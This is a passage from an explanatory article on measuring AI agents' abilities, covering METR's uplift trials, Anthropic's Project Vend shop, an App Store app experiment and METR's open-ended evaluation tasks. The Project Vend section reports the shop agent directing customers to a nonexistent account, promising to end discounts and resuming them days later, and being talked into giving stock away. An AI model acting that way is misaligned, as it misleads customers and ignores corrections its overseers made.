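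A further problem, as METR explains, is that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. Suppose a developer needs 40 minutes for each of three tasks when she works alone. With three agents running side by side, she finishes all three in one hour instead of two. But each task has taken 60 minutes instead of 40, so a trial that times single tasks measures a 50% slowdown.

These trials compare a person using AI with the same person working without it, so they do not measure the agent's success rate or time horizon. They do show that an agent's success on benchmark tasks is a poor predictor of how much time an expert will save.

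### A shop and an app

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the stock, set prices, ordered goods and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesalers.

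The shop lost money. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all customers were staff, the agent said it would end its discounts, but resumed them within days. A log of interventions would still record this as one correction.

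In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase. Newer models ran the shop with better software, including a record of what each item had cost, and a second agent acted as chief executive. The shop lost money in far fewer weeks. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before replying to a customer. Because Anthropic changed the models and the scaffold together, the better results reflect more than the models' progress.

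The agents were still easy to talk into bad deals. When the Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, including a PlayStation 5.

Project Vend has no human completion time because nobody ran the same shop for comparison, and a month of trading takes a month whoever is in charge. Profit would be a better measure than time, but it depends heavily on the customers. In this case they were Anthropic staff, who enjoyed testing the agent's limits and might have treated a human shopkeeper differently. A fair comparison would need several shops with similar customers, some run by people and some by agents.

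The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues have proposed that evaluators regularly run open-world evaluations, in which they give an agent a few long, real tasks and study closely what it did instead of relying on an automatic score. In their first experiment, in 2026, an agent wrote a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed one human intervention, which the researchers considered avoidable.

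This task has a clear outcome, because Apple either publishes an app or rejects it. But the time it takes includes waiting for Apple's review, which has nothing to do with the agent's ability. One success shows only that an agent can do such a task, and estimating how often agents succeed would take many more attempts. Submitting apps purely to measure a success rate would burden Apple's reviewers, a problem that test suites avoid.

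### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues keeps the repeatable format of a test suite but includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one task, models design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers score the designs. They are well placed to judge because they would be among the first to use a good design, but they may prefer designs that resemble their own.

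Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". A design could meet the bar without being useful if the bar is a minimum standard of quality. It might, for instance, be sound but measure something that existing tests already cover.

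The other task, scoring philosophical arguments, has a human baseline, and the models fall short of it. Judging arguments is a different skill from producing them, and it matters for research because someone has to decide which of many plausible ideas to pursue. If a model can generate ideas but can't tell which are good, a person has to choose among them.

Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on work that is hard to check will remain difficult to establish. The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is progress, but two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

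### A constant lag or slower growth

These results may mean that messiness makes tasks harder by a roughly constant factor, in which case agents will manage open-ended work some time after they manage equally long benchmark tasks. Or judgement may be a partly separate ability that improves more slowly. Suppose agents have a 16-hour horizon on benchmark tasks, doubling every four months, and a two-hour horizon on open-ended work. In the first case, their horizon on open-ended work would reach 16 hours in about a year, and in the second it would take longer.

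| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | 16 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Open-ended work, constant factor | 2 hours | 16 hours | 128 hours |
| Open-ended work, doubling every eight months | 2 hours | 5.7 hours | 16 hours |

If the factor is constant, the horizon for open-ended work always stays one year behind. If that horizon grows more slowly, it takes two years to reach 16 hours, and the delay keeps growing. Today's figures are the same either way, so only repeated measurements can distinguish the two cases.

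The similar trends on Kwa and colleagues' cleaner and messier tasks suggest a constant factor. In the maintainers' study, METR found that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the score on the automatic tests. This seems to be evidence against a constant factor, but METR considers it weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points when only models that led the field at their release are included, and in one of the three projects the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

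Even taken at face value, the 9.6-point difference is not evidence of slower growth. The agents' test score rose by about 28 points a year. If the maintainers had accepted a constant share of passing solutions, the adjusted acceptance rate would have risen by only about 16 points a year, 12 points more slowly than the test score. The actual difference was only 9.6 points, so the share they accepted did not fall as the models improved.

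The main reason to expect slower growth is that reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models, works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. METR thinks much depends on whether AI models can judge such tasks well enough to provide a training signal. If they can, developers could train models for documentation or research judgement much as they now train them to pass tests. Models are weak at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that judging this kind of work is still difficult for them.

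The widening gap that Naam sees at OpenAI is weaker evidence, because it appears mainly in the 80% horizon.

For code quality, a constant lag fits the evidence better. Models have improved at the things maintainers complained about, and clearer instructions or a second attempt could fix many of the remaining faults. Maintainers' standards may also change as agents write and review more of the code. For research judgement, the evidence is too thin to favour either reading. METR could learn more by having the same researchers score unlabelled designs from old models, new models and people every year, much as the maintainers reviewed human and AI code side by side.
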